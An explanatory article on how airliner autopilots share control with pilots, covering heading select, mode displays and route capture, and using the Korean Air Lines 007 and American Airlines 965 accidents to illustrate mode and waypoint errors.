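# Changing an aircraft's course without switching off the autopilot

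## How an autopilot divides the work with the pilot

An autopilot steers an aircraft along a path without a pilot's hands on the controls, but the pilot still decides the path and may change it in flight. Suppose the pilot of a cruising airliner wants to fly 30 degrees left of the planned route for a while, perhaps to avoid a thunderstorm. She doesn't want to control the bank, altitude and speed by hand while she does it, so she turns a knob until the window beside it shows the new heading (the direction the nose should point). The autopilot then banks the aircraft, levels the wings on that heading and holds the altitude throughout. A change like this, which leaves the automation doing at least part of the flying, is a partial intervention.

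An airliner flying at 450 knots and banked 25 degrees takes about half a minute to turn through 30 degrees. During the turn, the wings have to produce about 10 per cent more lift than in straight flight, or the aircraft sinks. A pilot flying by hand has to raise the nose slightly to produce that lift and add thrust to offset the extra drag. If she uses the knob instead, she supplies one number, and the automation controls the engines and moves the control surfaces.

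The first aircraft autopilot, which the Sperry Corporation developed in 1912, could do little more than hold an aircraft straight and level on a compass heading. On a modern airliner, the autopilot is one part of a flight guidance system. In *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), which advises manufacturers on how to meet certification rules, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses that term to include the autopilot, the automatic thrust control (autothrust) and the flight director, which draws steering cues on the pilot's display.

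### Three layers of control

Flying a stored route involves three layers of control, one inside another.

The outermost layer is the flight management computer. It uses the route the pilots have entered, the aircraft's position and data on its performance to compute a path and speed for each stretch of the route. It outputs a stream of targets, such as a heading, an altitude or a speed, that the autopilot has to reach and hold. For certification, the FAA treats route planning and path generation as outside the flight guidance system, but includes the link that carries the resulting commands.

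The guidance modes are the next layer. A mode is the rule the autopilot is currently following, such as "hold this heading" or "follow the stored route". It takes in targets, either from the flight management computer or from the knobs on the pilot's control panel, and measurements of what the aircraft is doing. According to an FAA handbook chapter for pilots, the usual inputs to a flight director include the air data computer, the attitude and heading sensors, the navigation sources, the control panel and feedback from the autopilot's servos. This layer outputs a bank angle, a pitch angle (how far the nose points up or down) and a thrust setting.

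The innermost layer is the servos, motors that move the ailerons and elevators until the aircraft's attitude matches the commanded bank and pitch. On fly-by-wire aircraft, the commands travel as electrical signals through the flight control computers, but the order of the layers is the same.

Two lines of arithmetic are enough to show how the inner layers fit together in heading select, the mode behind the pilot's knob. In simplified form:

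bank command = *k* × (target heading − present heading), up to a fixed limit

aileron command = *a* × (bank command − present bank) − *b* × (rate of roll)

Suppose *k* is 2.5 and the limit is 25 degrees. A heading error of 30 degrees would call for 75 degrees of bank, so the aircraft banks to the limit of 25 degrees. It holds that bank until 10 degrees of the turn remain, then the command shrinks with the error and the wings come level as the nose reaches the target. Throughout the turn, the second line makes the aircraft follow the bank command and corrects for gusts, while the term in *b* damps the roll so that the aircraft does not overshoot. *Successive loop closure*, a set of notes on Beard and McLain's autopilot textbook, describes the same structure, with an outer loop that holds the course and an inner loop that holds the bank. The designer makes the inner loop much faster so that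 the bank settles before the direction of flight has changed much. Airliner software is more elaborate.

Each layer uses only the numbers it receives. Heading select produces the same turn whether the pilot set the new heading to avoid a storm or by mistake.

None of the three layers learns. The gains, the bank limit and the conditions for switching modes are fixed rules that the manufacturer writes and the regulator certifies, and they don't change from flight to flight. The FAA advises manufacturers to document how the system behaves in each mode and to show compliance through some combination of analysis, laboratory tests, simulator trials and flight tests. It also refers them to the industry's standard for airborne software. An autopilot of this kind can still surprise a pilot, but only because she did not know or had forgotten a rule, or because of a fault.

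### Where the pilot can step in

Because the layers are nested, a pilot can replace the output of one and leave everything beneath it running. There are four places to do so:

- She can edit the route, which means that she decides where the aircraft should go and the automation keeps the work of computing the path and flying it.
- She can change a target or a mode, which means that she decides the heading, altitude or speed directly and the autopilot keeps the work of reaching and holding it.
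- She can press on the controls with the autopilot still engaged, which means that she decides the aircraft's attitude for the moment and the autopilot, if its design allows this, keeps the stabilising and holds the result when she lets go.
- She can disengage the autopilot, which means that she decides every movement of the control surfaces and the automation keeps only what she leaves switched on, such as the thrust control and the steering cues.

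According to the reference article *Automatic Flight*, pilots call programming the flight management computer "strategic" operation, because it serves a longer-term goal, and working the control panel "tactical". The pilot with a storm ahead is acting tactically. She could get a similar path by adding points to the stored route, but that takes more keystrokes, and she may not yet know how far around the storm she will have to go.

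A pilot can also move the flight controls while the autopilot is on, but the effect depends on the aircraft. Some aircraft have control wheel steering, a mode in which the pilot manoeuvres by hand through the autopilot's own control path. In a computer simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center, Wehrend gave pilots two ways to command an experimental control system: a stick, wheel and throttle whose signals passed through the automatic control logic, or a panel for selecting ordinary modes such as altitude and heading hold. On an aircraft without control wheel steering, pressure on the controls is an override, an attempt to oppose or alter what the autopilot is doing without first switching it off. Certification has separate requirements for overrides.

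The US rule requires a quick-release control on both control wheels for disengaging the autopilot, and the FAA advises that a pilot should be able to find and press it without looking or shifting her grip. A visible and audible warning must follow, because someone must take the controls at once. The autothrust has its own release on the thrust levers and its own alert, so it may still be controlling the engines after the pilot disengages the autopilot.

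### Roll, pitch and thrust

The pilot and the automation can also divide control by axis. Roll banks the wings to turn the aircraft, pitch raises or lowers the nose, and thrust is engine power. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) quotes Sunjoo Advani, who heads an aviation consultancy, telling an airline-training conference that "Manual and Automation are not a binary choice" and that there are "mixed modes" too. He prepared the talk with the FAA's Kathy Abbott. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), from the Pan American regional aviation safety group (RASG-PA), also allows for mixed control by defining manual flight as the pilot physically controlling pitch, roll, yaw "and/or" thrust.

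Thrust is the easiest of these to separate. *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA's guidance to airlines on procedures and training, encourages practice with mixtures of automation. In one of its examples, the autopilot is on and the autothrust is off, so the pilot works the thrust levers while the autopilot holds pitch and roll. In another, the pilot flies by hand while the autothrust controls the speed.

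Roll and pitch are harder to separate. The FAA advises that a single switch should engage the autopilot in both, and that a manufacturer who sees a need to engage them separately should show the crew the state of each axis. On most airliners, then, a pilot separates the two by choosing modes, rather than by flying pitch by hand while the autopilot controls roll. Heading select controls roll and altitude hold controls pitch, and the pilot can change one without changing the other.

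The division is never complete, because the axes affect one another. A turn needs more lift, as above, and an aircraft slows if it pitches up or if thrust falls. Two automatic functions that both controlled speed, one through the elevators and one through the engines, could work against each other, and the FAA advises that it should not be possible to select them together. When the pitch mode changes, what the autothrust controls may therefore have to change too.

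### Modes and the mode display

An autopilot can follow any of a dozen or more rules, so the pilots need to know which ones apply now. They read this from the mode display, a line at the top of their main flight screens, usually with one column each for thrust, roll and pitch. Before the turn, the pilot in the example would see LNAV or NAV, the label for the route-following mode, in the roll column. Afterwards she would see HDG or HDG SEL, for heading select. The pitch column would still show that the autopilot was holding the altitude.

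The display also shows armed modes, which take effect only when the aircraft meets their conditions. In a climb, for example, the altitude capture mode is armed most of the way up and becomes active as the aircraft nears the chosen altitude. The FAA recommends showing armed and active modes in different positions and colours, and marking the change from armed to active with a box or a flash for about ten seconds. It specifically recommends showing the crew altitude capture, even though the mode is brief, because a pilot's action during capture may have a different effect from the same action a moment earlier.

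A mode reversion is a mode change that the crew did not request, often a side effect of something else the pilot has done. The US certification rule requires manufacturers to show the crew these reversions, along with the current and armed modes, and does not accept the position of a selector switch as an indication. The switch shows only what the pilot asked for, and the system may never have accepted that request or may have changed mode since.

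Crews can miss a mode change even when the display is good. The FAA acknowledges that, in service, mode labels alone have sometimes been too unclear or too weak to catch a crew's attention, especially when the crew was busy. It asks designers to consider the consequences of a missed change and to add an alert where those consequences are serious. Under the FAA handbook, pilots must be certain which mode is active and know what that mode does in their particular system. For example, a pilot can read HDG SEL correctly and still be wrong about what else changed when the label appeared.

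### Who is flying

An airliner has two pilots, and at any moment one is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring. Under the FAA's guidance to airlines, the pilot flying is responsible for controlling the flightpath by "any appropriate combination of manual or autoflight inputs". A footnote adds that she "is always controlling the airplane" whether the automation is on or off, so turning a knob on the autopilot counts as flying. The pilot monitoring checks that the path is correct, takes on as much of the other work as possible, such as messages to the company, and stands ready to intervene. Both must know where the aircraft is going and where it should be going, and be able to fly it there by hand.

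The FAA says it framed its advisory guidance this way because an airline whose policies cover only the use of automation can end up shifting responsibility for the flightpath onto the automation, when that responsibility should stay with the pilots at all times.

Hand-flying takes up very little flight time. In March 2024, RASG-PA reported that manual flight averaged less than five minutes per flight, based on the flight-data programmes of three large airlines. In *How long do pilots really spend on autopilot?*, Barry (2018) of Cranfield University analysed a year of recorder data from one fleet of Airbus A319s, covering about 14,000 mostly short flights that averaged just under 72 minutes in the air. The autopilot was off for less than seven minutes and 20 seconds on 95 per cent of them. On nearly 80 per cent, it was off for only four minutes, including take-off and landing, which is less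 than 6 per cent of an average flight.

Barry counted only the time with the autopilot disengaged. His total therefore excludes the time when a pilot changes heading, altitude or route through the autopilot, although on the FAA's account she is still controlling the aircraft. Pilots do nearly all the steering on an airline flight this way. Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer at Pennsylvania State University, gave a similar range for the time with the autopilot disengaged, two to seven minutes, in a talk reported in the Volpe Center's *Rethinking the Human-Autonomy Architecture* (2017). She saw a difficulty in this because the less pilots do the core work of flying, the further they are from it, "but you still have to recognize when to step in."

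## Turning the heading knob, and returning to the route

A detour around a storm usually begins with a radio call. The pilot in the example is cruising at 450 knots with the autopilot following the stored route, and her weather radar shows a storm about 60 miles ahead. A controller is keeping other aircraft clear of her expected path, so the pilot monitoring asks him for permission to deviate before she leaves it. He might clear the crew to fly up to 20 nautical miles left of the route and then straight to a named point further along it "when able", which lets the crew decide when to return.

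She turns the heading knob until the window shows a heading 30 degrees to the left of the current one. The aircraft does not turn yet, because the route-following mode is still active and does not use the number in the window. She also has to change the mode, and how she does this depends on the manufacturer. The Airbus column below is based on *Flight Control Unit*, from FlyByWire's documentation for its flight-simulator recreation of the A320.

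| Step | Typical Boeing | Airbus A320 |
|---|---|---|
| Set the heading | Turn the knob; the window already shows a heading | Turn the knob; a number replaces the dashes in the window |
| Engage heading select | Press the heading select switch | Pull the knob |
| Check the roll column | HDG SEL | HDG |
| Ask for the route again | Press the LNAV switch | Push the knob |
| Check the roll column | LNAV active | NAV active |

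On several Boeing types, pressing the centre of the heading knob starts heading select, whereas pressing the Airbus knob commands a return to the route. Dashes in the A320's heading window mean that the flight management computer is controlling the heading. If the pilot dials in a heading but does not pull the knob within 45 seconds, perhaps because the controller calls, the dashes return and the aircraft continues towards the storm.

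After engaging the mode, she checks for the new label in the roll column, the selected-heading marker on the compass, and a bank to the left. On an A320 she also reads the pitch column, because changing the lateral mode can alter how the aircraft descends.

### How far the detour goes

In a banked turn, the lift from the wings tilts with the aircraft. Call the lift *L*, the bank angle *φ*, the mass *m*, the speed *v* and the rate of turn *ω*. The vertical part of the lift carries the weight, and the sideways part bends the path:

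*L* cos *φ* = *mg*

*L* sin *φ* = *mvω*

Dividing the second line by the first gives the rate of turn:

*ω* = *g* tan *φ* / *v*

Mass cancels out of the equation for turn rate, so a full aircraft and an empty one turn at the same rate if they fly at the same speed and bank angle. At a true airspeed of 450 knots, or about 231 metres a second, and 25 degrees of bank, the rate is about 1.1 degrees a second. The turn through 30 degrees takes about 27 seconds, plus a few more to roll into and out of the bank. The arc has a radius of 6.3 nautical miles, and the aircraft moves less than a mile sideways during the turn.

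Most of the sideways movement comes after the turn. In five minutes on the new heading, the aircraft covers 37.5 miles. In still air, this puts it about 19 miles off the route, since the sine of 30 degrees is one half. Returning at the same angle takes another five minutes. The two legs total 75 miles, compared with 65 along the route, so the detour adds about 10 miles, or 80 seconds.

To stay within her 20-mile clearance, she has to begin the turn back a little before the five minutes are up. The turn at the start adds nearly a mile, and the aircraft keeps moving outwards for nearly another mile while it turns back parallel to the route. Counting both, it would reach about 20.5 miles if she waited the full five minutes.

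### Which way the aircraft turns

When the new heading is close to 180 degrees away, the autopilot could reach it by turning either way. Under the FAA's certification guidance, the aircraft should take the shorter way when heading select first engages. Once the mode is active, the aircraft must turn the way the pilot turns the knob, even if the other way is shorter. The requirement to follow the knob is based on the regulation about how cockpit controls move, which also requires a clockwise turn of the control wheel to lower the right wing.

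Suppose the aircraft is heading east, on 090 degrees, and the controller asks for a right turn onto 280. That is 190 degrees to the right or 170 to the left. The aircraft turns right if the pilot engages heading select and then winds the knob clockwise to 280, but left if she winds the knob to 280 before engaging the mode. In both cases, the window shows 280 and the mode display shows heading select. At 450 knots, the two turns would end about 25 miles apart. The controller may have chosen a right turn because of traffic or high ground on the left.

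Once heading select is active, the pilot can predict the direction of the turn from the way she turns the knob. When she engages the mode, she has to work out the direction by subtracting one heading from another, and if the difference is near 180 degrees, a small error can reverse the answer. She can avoid this problem by setting a small turn to the right before engaging the mode, then turning the knob the rest of the way.

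The simplified control law in the previous section needs an addition to behave like this. To turn the shorter way, the software brings the difference between the target and present headings into the range from −180 to +180 degrees, so a difference of +190 becomes −170 and the aircraft banks left. To follow the knob, the software has to track how far the pilot has turned the knob and leave +190 unchanged.

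That count can have limits. On the system described in Garmin's *Heading Select Mode (HDG)* (2026), a manual page for pilots, turning the knob 270 degrees to the right turns the aircraft 270 degrees to the right, but a change of more than 330 degrees at a time reverses the turn. Garmin also explains that if a pilot synchronises the selected heading to the present heading during a turn, the aircraft overshoots that heading because it needs time to level its wings, then banks the other way to return to it.

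Heading hold, a separate mode on many aircraft, works differently when selected during a turn. Under FAA guidance, the autopilot should level the wings first and then hold the heading the aircraft has reached by then, so the aircraft does not turn back to an earlier heading. A pilot who wants to stop turning needs to know which behaviour to expect.

### Arming the return

Once past the storm, the pilot turns the knob to a heading 30 degrees to the right of the route and selects the route-following mode. The aircraft is still many miles from the route, so the mode cannot engage immediately. According to the FAA, it should arm, then engage at a point from which the aircraft can join the route smoothly. Pilots call this capture. Until then, the autopilot continues to steer in heading select mode.

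The point at which capture should begin depends on the angle of approach. With a turn radius of 6.3 miles, an aircraft closing at 30 degrees has to start its final turn 0.85 miles before the route. At 90 degrees, it has to start 6.3 miles before, or it will fly straight across. Capture logic therefore has to account for both the distance from the route and the rate of closure. On the aircraft in *TM 1-1510-225-10*, a US Army flying manual, pressing the navigation button either arms the mode or starts the capture immediately, depending on the distance from the selected course and the rate of closure. Once capture begins, it cancels the lateral mode that was previously steering the aircraft.

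While waiting for capture, the crew needs to see both modes. In another Army manual, *TM 1-1510-218-10*, after the pilot presses a button to follow a radio beacon, the lights for heading select and the armed navigation mode both stay on until capture, then go out. If both lights stay on longer than the pilot expects, she has a reason to check her position.

Arming a mode does not turn the aircraft towards the route. If the pilot's heading runs parallel to the route or away from it, heading select keeps that heading and the other mode stays armed. After she presses the switch, the detour continues until the label changes from armed to active and the distance from the route falls to zero. From 19 miles out, closing at 30 degrees, that takes about five minutes, long enough for a crew to start doing something else.

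### What the stored route had been taking care of

While heading select is active, the pilot also takes on work that the stored route was doing for her.

In the route-following mode, the computer turns the nose into a crosswind far enough to keep the aircraft on its path. Heading select holds only the direction of the nose, so a crosswind pushes the aircraft sideways. Suppose the pilot sets the knob to 30 degrees left of the route's direction and a 50-knot wind blows across the route from the right. After five minutes the aircraft is about 23 miles from the route instead of 19, and outside its clearance. With the same wind from the left, it is less than 15 miles from the route, perhaps still in the storm. Some aircraft offer a track select mode, in which the pilot sets the direction of the path over the ground and the autopilot corrects for the wind. On the A320, a button switches the knob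 between heading and track.

Route designers check the ground for a set distance on each side of the route, and 19 miles can be well beyond that distance. This rarely matters in the cruise, since the aircraft is far above any mountain. In a descent, the crew has to find a safe altitude for the ground below them, because heading select does not provide one.

A route also avoids closed airspace and may carry altitude limits at particular points. The pilot has to check that her detour stays out of closed airspace, and work out whether she still has to meet the altitude limits. The computer's estimates of fuel and arrival time may assume that she rejoins the route sooner than she will. The next point on the route may now be beside or behind the aircraft, so she should check which leg she is about to rejoin. She can edit the route to remove the point she has passed, though an edit of that kind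 played a part in the crash of American Airlines 965 in 1995.

### Choosing between the knob and the hands

She could also have flown the detour by hand. *Flightpath Management*, guidance to airlines that the FAA still lists as active, puts keeping the aircraft on a safe and correct path ahead of everything else the crew does. The FAA wants pilots to be proficient in every way of doing this and in choosing the right system and mode at the right time.

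The FAA leaves the detailed choice to the airlines. It recommends, but does not require, that each airline write guidance for its own aircraft, routes and culture. The guidance should explain what the airline's systems are useful for, which combinations suit which situations, how the pilots divide tasks, and what they do about a malfunction for which no procedure exists. The FAA based these recommendations on studies of accidents and incidents, after one of its own teams reported in 1996 that crews had trouble managing automation and keeping track of their situation.

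According to an FAA handbook chapter, letting the autopilot fly reduces total workload, whereas flying by hand while following the flight director's cues increases it greatly. The heading knob therefore has a clear advantage near a storm, when the crew already has to interpret the radar picture, talk to a controller and prepare the cabin for turbulence. Using the knob also keeps the autopilot's altitude hold on, which at cruising altitude keeps the aircraft away from traffic above and below.

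The main argument for hand-flying is that pilots who always use the knob get little practice for the day when the autopilot fails. The FAA guidance encourages them to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand, at least periodically, and potentially a whole flight. Airlines are supposed to identify suitable times for this practice, and a detour around a storm is a poor one.

The FAA also warns against training that teaches the steps of a procedure at the expense of the "big picture". A crew can perform the heading select steps correctly and still fail to check, ten minutes later, whether the aircraft is where it should be.

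### Korean Air Lines 007

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 near the island of Sakhalin, killing all 246 passengers and 23 crew, according to Code7700's *Case Study Korean Air Lines 007*, an article for pilots. Flight 007 was flying from Anchorage to Seoul and had gone far north of its route, across Soviet territory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, investigated that year without the flight recorders, and again in 1993 after Russia had released them.

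The flight began with a heading and a clearance much like those in the storm example. The radio beacon at Anchorage was out of service. Two minutes after take-off, with the aircraft heading 220 degrees, the controller cleared it to fly directly, "when able", to a beacon at Bethel in western Alaska. At about the same time, the crew engaged the autopilot, and the aircraft turned to a magnetic heading of about 245 degrees, roughly towards Bethel. Beyond Bethel, the planned route crossed the North Pacific close to Soviet airspace.

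The route was stored in the aircraft's three inertial navigation systems (INS), which work out position from measured accelerations, without outside signals. Each could hold nine points and send steering commands to the autopilot. A cockpit switch selected what the autopilot followed, and the crew had set it to HDG, the heading mode, for take-off. To follow the route, they had to turn it to INS.

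According to the flight data recorder, the aircraft reached the heading of 245 degrees three minutes after lift-off and stayed between 244.9 and 246.0 degrees for more than five hours, until the attack. ICAO's investigators concluded that only an autopilot could have held a heading so accurately, and the recorder data confirmed that one was engaged throughout.

The recorded headings also ruled out the INS as the source of the steering. The INS works from true north, while the recorder stored headings relative to magnetic north, and the angle between the two changes from place to place. Near Anchorage, magnetic north lay 24 degrees east of true north; at Sakhalin, it lay more than 8 degrees west. If the autopilot had been following the stored route, the magnetic heading would have changed as that angle changed, and again at each bend in the route. Instead, the recorder showed a constant magnetic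 heading of 245 degrees. This meant a true heading of 269 degrees near Anchorage and about 237 at Sakhalin, so the aircraft flew a long, unplanned curve. The crew did not adjust the heading with the knob along the way.

ICAO could only infer why the autopilot stayed in heading mode, and it left two explanations open. The crew may never have moved the switch from HDG. Or they may have turned it to INS when the aircraft was more than 7.5 nautical miles from the desired track, the limit for capture, and not closing on it. The route-following mode would then have stayed armed without engaging, and the heading mode would have kept steering. ICAO judged it virtually impossible that INS faults could have produced the same record.

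The distances narrow the second explanation somewhat. The aircraft passed about 6 miles north of a beacon at Cairn Mountain, apparently the second point in the stored route, and would still have been inside the capture limit there. If the crew had armed the mode before that point, it should have captured the track. So if they did turn the switch, they probably turned it later, when the aircraft was already too far from the track and moving farther away.

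Both explanations depend on the crew missing what the mode panels showed. Neither the autopilot's panel nor the flight director's indicated when the heading mode was in use. If the crew left the switch at HDG, the only clue on the panels was the absence of a navigation label. If they armed the INS mode, the panels showed it as armed but did not show that the heading mode was steering. ICAO found that these displays may have contributed to the crew's failure to notice, and that most newer aircraft showed the heading mode.

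#### The checks that could have caught it

The crew's first good opportunity to notice the error came at Bethel, after 49 minutes. The airline's procedures called for them to fly carefully over this last beacon before the ocean, compare the INS with it, and check their track on the way out. The aircraft passed 12 miles to the north. That type of INS drifted by less than 2 miles an hour, so in ICAO's view a 12-mile gap should have led the crew to check their navigation at once. But over the roughly 350 miles from Anchorage, 12 miles sideways is an angle of only about two degrees, which nobody would notice from the view outside.

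The error grew from there. According to ICAO's reconstruction, the aircraft was about 60 miles north of the first reporting point over the ocean, 100 miles north of the next and 160 miles north of the one after. The INS would still have lit its alert light at each point on the route and then registered the point as passed, because it did so even when the aircraft flew by at a distance. A crew relying on the light would have seen the usual sign that all was well.

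Other readings would have contradicted it. The aircraft's coordinates did not match those of the point, and the INS could display the growing distance from the track. The remaining distance to each point did not match the remaining time. With some instrument settings, the track deviation needle would have been at its limit. The weather radar could have shown the coast of Kamchatka and the Kuril Islands in the wrong places, and ICAO concluded that either the radar was not working properly or the crew did not use it to map the ground.

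The INS recorded none of this, so the investigators had to infer what the crew's displays showed from the way the equipment worked. They had direct evidence that the crew missed one clue. About five hours into the flight, the crew talked by radio with another Korean Air Lines flight, which both crews believed was four minutes behind flight 007 on the same route. The other aircraft had a tailwind that flight 007 did not. After a pause, a pilot on flight 007 replied, "maybe it can be so." ICAO took this as a sign that the crew had reduced awareness of their situation. It also thought they might have been tired, because they had crossed many time zones in the days before, but it did not establish this. It found no evidence that the crew knew they were off the route.

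Code7700 concludes that crews should plot their position as a check on all their other procedures. The plot does not depend on the mode display or on anyone's memory of moving a switch.

Other crews had made the same mistake and survived. ICAO reviewed similar incidents and found that crews fairly often used heading select to avoid weather or follow a controller's new routing, then failed to notice that the autopilot had not gone back to the INS. Most aircraft strayed by less than 60 miles, but one strayed 250 miles in May 1983. In September 1983, the month flight 007 was lost, the captain of another 747 changed heading through the autopilot after a rerouting and did not select the INS again. All the navigation equipment was working, but neither pilot checked the mode indicators. Some two hours later, when the aircraft was about 60 miles off track, the flight engineer asked where they were.

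## American Airlines 965: changing the route in the computer

Once past the storm, the pilot can return to the route by giving the flight management computer a "direct to" command, without working out a heading. She types the name of a waypoint (a named position, often a radio beacon), and the computer looks up its coordinates in a navigation database. It then calculates a straight path there from the aircraft's present position and draws it on the map display. On a Boeing 757, the proposed path appears as a white dashed line. When the pilot presses the execute key, the line turns solid magenta, and an autopilot in route-following mode turns the aircraft to follow it.

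With the heading knob, the pilot specifies a direction. With direct-to, she specifies a place, and the direction follows from where the aircraft and the waypoint are. Over a hundred miles or so, flat-map arithmetic is close enough:

north = 60 × (waypoint latitude − aircraft latitude)

east = 60 × (waypoint longitude − aircraft longitude) × cos(latitude)

tan(direction) = east / north

The angles are in degrees, with west longitudes negative, and the distances are in nautical miles. The computer repeats this kind of calculation throughout the leg.

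Mistakes with the two commands also have different effects. If the pilot sets the knob 10 degrees off, the aircraft flies 10 degrees off, and she can compare the number in the window with the one she meant. If she types one wrong letter, the aircraft may turn in any direction, and because she never chose a direction, she has to check the dashed line to see where it will turn before she presses execute.

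Direct-to also removes the waypoints before the one she names. On a published arrival, those waypoints keep the aircraft over ground that the route's designers have checked.

### A late change of runway

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami with 163 people on board, was descending towards Cali, Colombia. The times and positions here come from the official investigation, the *Cali Accident Report* (1996) by Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil.

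Cali's airport lies in a long, narrow valley that runs north to south, with mountains of up to 14,000 feet on both sides. The flight was coming from the north, nearly two hours late. The crew had planned to fly past the airport to the Cali radio beacon, turn round and land northwards on runway 01. The first officer was flying, and the captain was working the radio.

Just before 21:35, the controller cleared the flight to the Cali beacon and asked the crew to report passing Tulua, a beacon about 33 miles north of the airport. The captain took this as permission to fly straight to Cali and read it back that way, and the controller said "affirmative". At 21:35:28 the captain told the first officer that he had put "direct Cali" into the computer. That command deleted Tulua from the displayed route, although the crew still had to report passing it.

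A minute later, the controller offered runway 19, the same strip in the opposite direction, which the crew could reach straight from the north. The pilots agreed in a four-second exchange. The first officer said they would have to "scramble to get down". They now had to find another chart, study it, reprogram the computer and lose height faster, within a few minutes. To steepen the descent, they extended the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that reduce lift and add drag.

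The new arrival began at Tulua and continued to Rozo, a beacon about two miles short of the runway. At 21:37:29, the captain asked whether the flight could go direct to Rozo and then fly the Rozo arrival. The controller again said "affirmative", but again asked for a report at Tulua. He later told investigators that the request had made little sense to him, since Rozo was almost at the runway, and that he would have said so to a Spanish-speaking crew. His English was not good enough to question the pilots, and he had no radar to show him where they were going.

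### One letter, two beacons

The crew's approach chart marked Rozo with the letter R. One of the pilots entered R in the computer, selected the first beacon it listed, which was Romeo in Bogota, and executed a direct course to it.

The Colombian government had assigned the letter R to both beacons, and both transmitted it in Morse code on the same frequency. Jeppesen Sanderson, the company that supplied the navigation data, could not store two beacons in one country under the same identifier. It entered Romeo first, because Bogota was the larger city and had the larger airport. The computer then rejected R for Rozo because it was already in use. The industry's naming standard allowed a short name to serve as its own identifier, so Rozo went into the database as ROZO. Jeppesen also supplied the chart, which followed a different convention and showed Rozo as R.

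The coordinates in the Colombian report give the effect of the two entries on an aircraft over Tulua:

| Entry | Beacon | Distance from Tulua | True direction from Tulua |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROZO | Rozo, near Cali's runway | 31 miles | 197 degrees |
| R | Romeo, in Bogota | 132 miles | 075 degrees |

Typing R brought up a list of 12 beacons, nearest first. Rozo was about 100 miles nearer than Romeo, so a pilot near Tulua had good reason to expect it at the top, but it was not on the list. Aeronautica Civil called the choice of the first beacon a logical assumption and found that nobody had told the crew about the difference between the chart and the database.

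The pilots could still have caught the mistake. American required its pilots to verify the coordinates of a new waypoint and get the other pilot's agreement before executing a change of course, but the crew did neither. When investigators entered R in a simulator, the dashed line ran off the map towards the east-northeast, while Cali lay to the south. A glance at the map before pressing execute would probably have revealed the mistake.

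The flight data recorder did not store what the pilots typed, but investigators recovered a memory card from the wrecked computer. When they restored its contents, the display showed a leg to R on a course of 066 degrees, and the coordinates for R were those of Romeo. The Colombian report does not establish which pilot made the entry. American Airlines' investigators concluded that it was the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *American Airlines Blames Code in Computer for Colombia Crash*.

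### The turn back

After passing Tulua, the aircraft turned left, away from the valley, and flew roughly east for about a minute. It kept descending because the direct-to command had changed its lateral path without affecting the descent the crew had already set up.

At 21:38:49, the first officer asked where they were. Nine seconds later, he asked where they were heading, and the captain said he didn't know. Both were trying to find the Tulua beacon, which was already behind them, but the display gave them too little information to see this. The captain kept searching for the beacon through the computer. Aeronautica Civil thought his continued searching understandable, because pilots often got confused by the computer and usually resolved the confusion by continuing to use it.

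Soon after 21:39:30, the captain told the first officer to come right. At 21:40:01, he told the controller they were 38 miles north of Cali and asked whether they should go to Tulua and then fly the Rozo arrival. They would have had to turn round to do so. By 21:40:49, the first officer no longer wanted to go to Tulua and proposed flying to the extended centreline of the runway. The captain suggested flying direct to Rozo.

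The aircraft's last recorded heading was 223 degrees magnetic. From the crash site, Rozo was about 22 miles away on a true bearing of about 227 degrees, so the crew had the aircraft pointed almost exactly where they wanted to go. A straight course to Rozo was safe from Tulua, but the crew had started the correction well east of the arrival path, and a ridge now stood between them and the runway.

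They also never stopped the descent. Shortly before 21:40:25, the captain reported 10,000 feet, about 1,000 feet above the top of the ridge. Levelling off there would have kept the aircraft above the ridge while they worked out their position, though not above the highest mountains in the area. At 21:41:02, the captain reported 9,000 feet.

The ground proximity warning sounded at 21:41:15. The first officer raised the nose and added full power, but neither pilot retracted the speedbrakes. The voice recording ended thirteen seconds later, when the aircraft struck trees at about 8,900 feet on a mountain called El Deluvio, 33 miles northeast of the Cali beacon. The crash killed 159 people, including all eight crew, and four passengers survived. An initial performance study found that if the crew had retracted the speedbrakes one second after starting the climb, the aircraft could have been 150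 feet above the point of impact and still climbing, so it might have cleared the trees.

### Crew and design

Aeronautica Civil named four probable causes, and all four concern the crew:

- They did not plan or carry out the approach adequately, and they used the automation badly.
- They did not abandon the approach despite many signs that they should.
- They lost awareness of their vertical path, the terrain and the position of the radio beacons.
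- They did not go back to basic radio navigation when navigating through the computer became confusing and took up too much of their attention.

The investigators listed four contributing factors, two of which involved the design of the equipment. The computer deleted intermediate waypoints after a direct-to command, and names in its database differed from those on the charts. Boeing had already developed a software change that kept the waypoints on the display, but this aircraft did not have it. The other two factors were the crew's haste and the extended speedbrakes. The investigators concluded that the controller did not contribute to the accident.

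A longer count comes from Simmon (1998), in *Boeing 757 CFIT Accident at Cali, Colombia, Becomes Focus of Lessons Learned*, who identified 27 errors. ("CFIT" stands for controlled flight into terrain, a crash in which a working aircraft flies into the ground.)

A federal judge in Miami ruled that the pilots had committed wilful misconduct, which left juries to decide only how much the families should receive. An appeals court overturned the ruling and held that a jury should decide fault, as CBS News' *Cali Crash Case Overturned* reported.

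American had paid $300 million to victims and their families, according to Out-Law, and it sued Jeppesen and Honeywell, the maker of the flight management computer, to recover its costs. After a nine-week trial, a jury found American 75 per cent responsible, Jeppesen 17 per cent and Honeywell 8 per cent. It also found that the two suppliers had produced a defective product, according to CBS News' *Jury*. Aviation Week's *Jury Finds Jeppesen, Honeywell Partially At Fault In Cali Crash* reported that American said it agreed with the verdict.

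The jury's percentages divide liability and don't measure how much each failure added to the risk, but they fit the technical evidence reasonably well. The database made it easy to enter the wrong waypoint, and the crew couldn't have picked the correct one from the list. They could easily have caught the error before the aircraft turned, and they had more than three minutes after the turn to stop descending.

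The accident also prompted a requirement for terrain awareness and warning systems in transport aircraft, according to the FAA's summary of the crash, *Boeing 757-223*. These systems compare the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the ground, so they can warn of a mountain ahead. The older system on flight 965 relied mainly on the aircraft's height above the ground directly below.

### "Children of the Magenta"

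In 1996, American asked Warren Vanderburgh, one of its pilots and a former Air Force pilot, to look at accidents, incidents and violations that seemed to involve too much dependence on automation. In April 1997, he gave a lecture on the subject at the airline's training academy in Dallas. The lecture's title, "Children of the Magenta Line" (often shortened to "Children of the Magenta"), refers to the colour of the active route on the map display.

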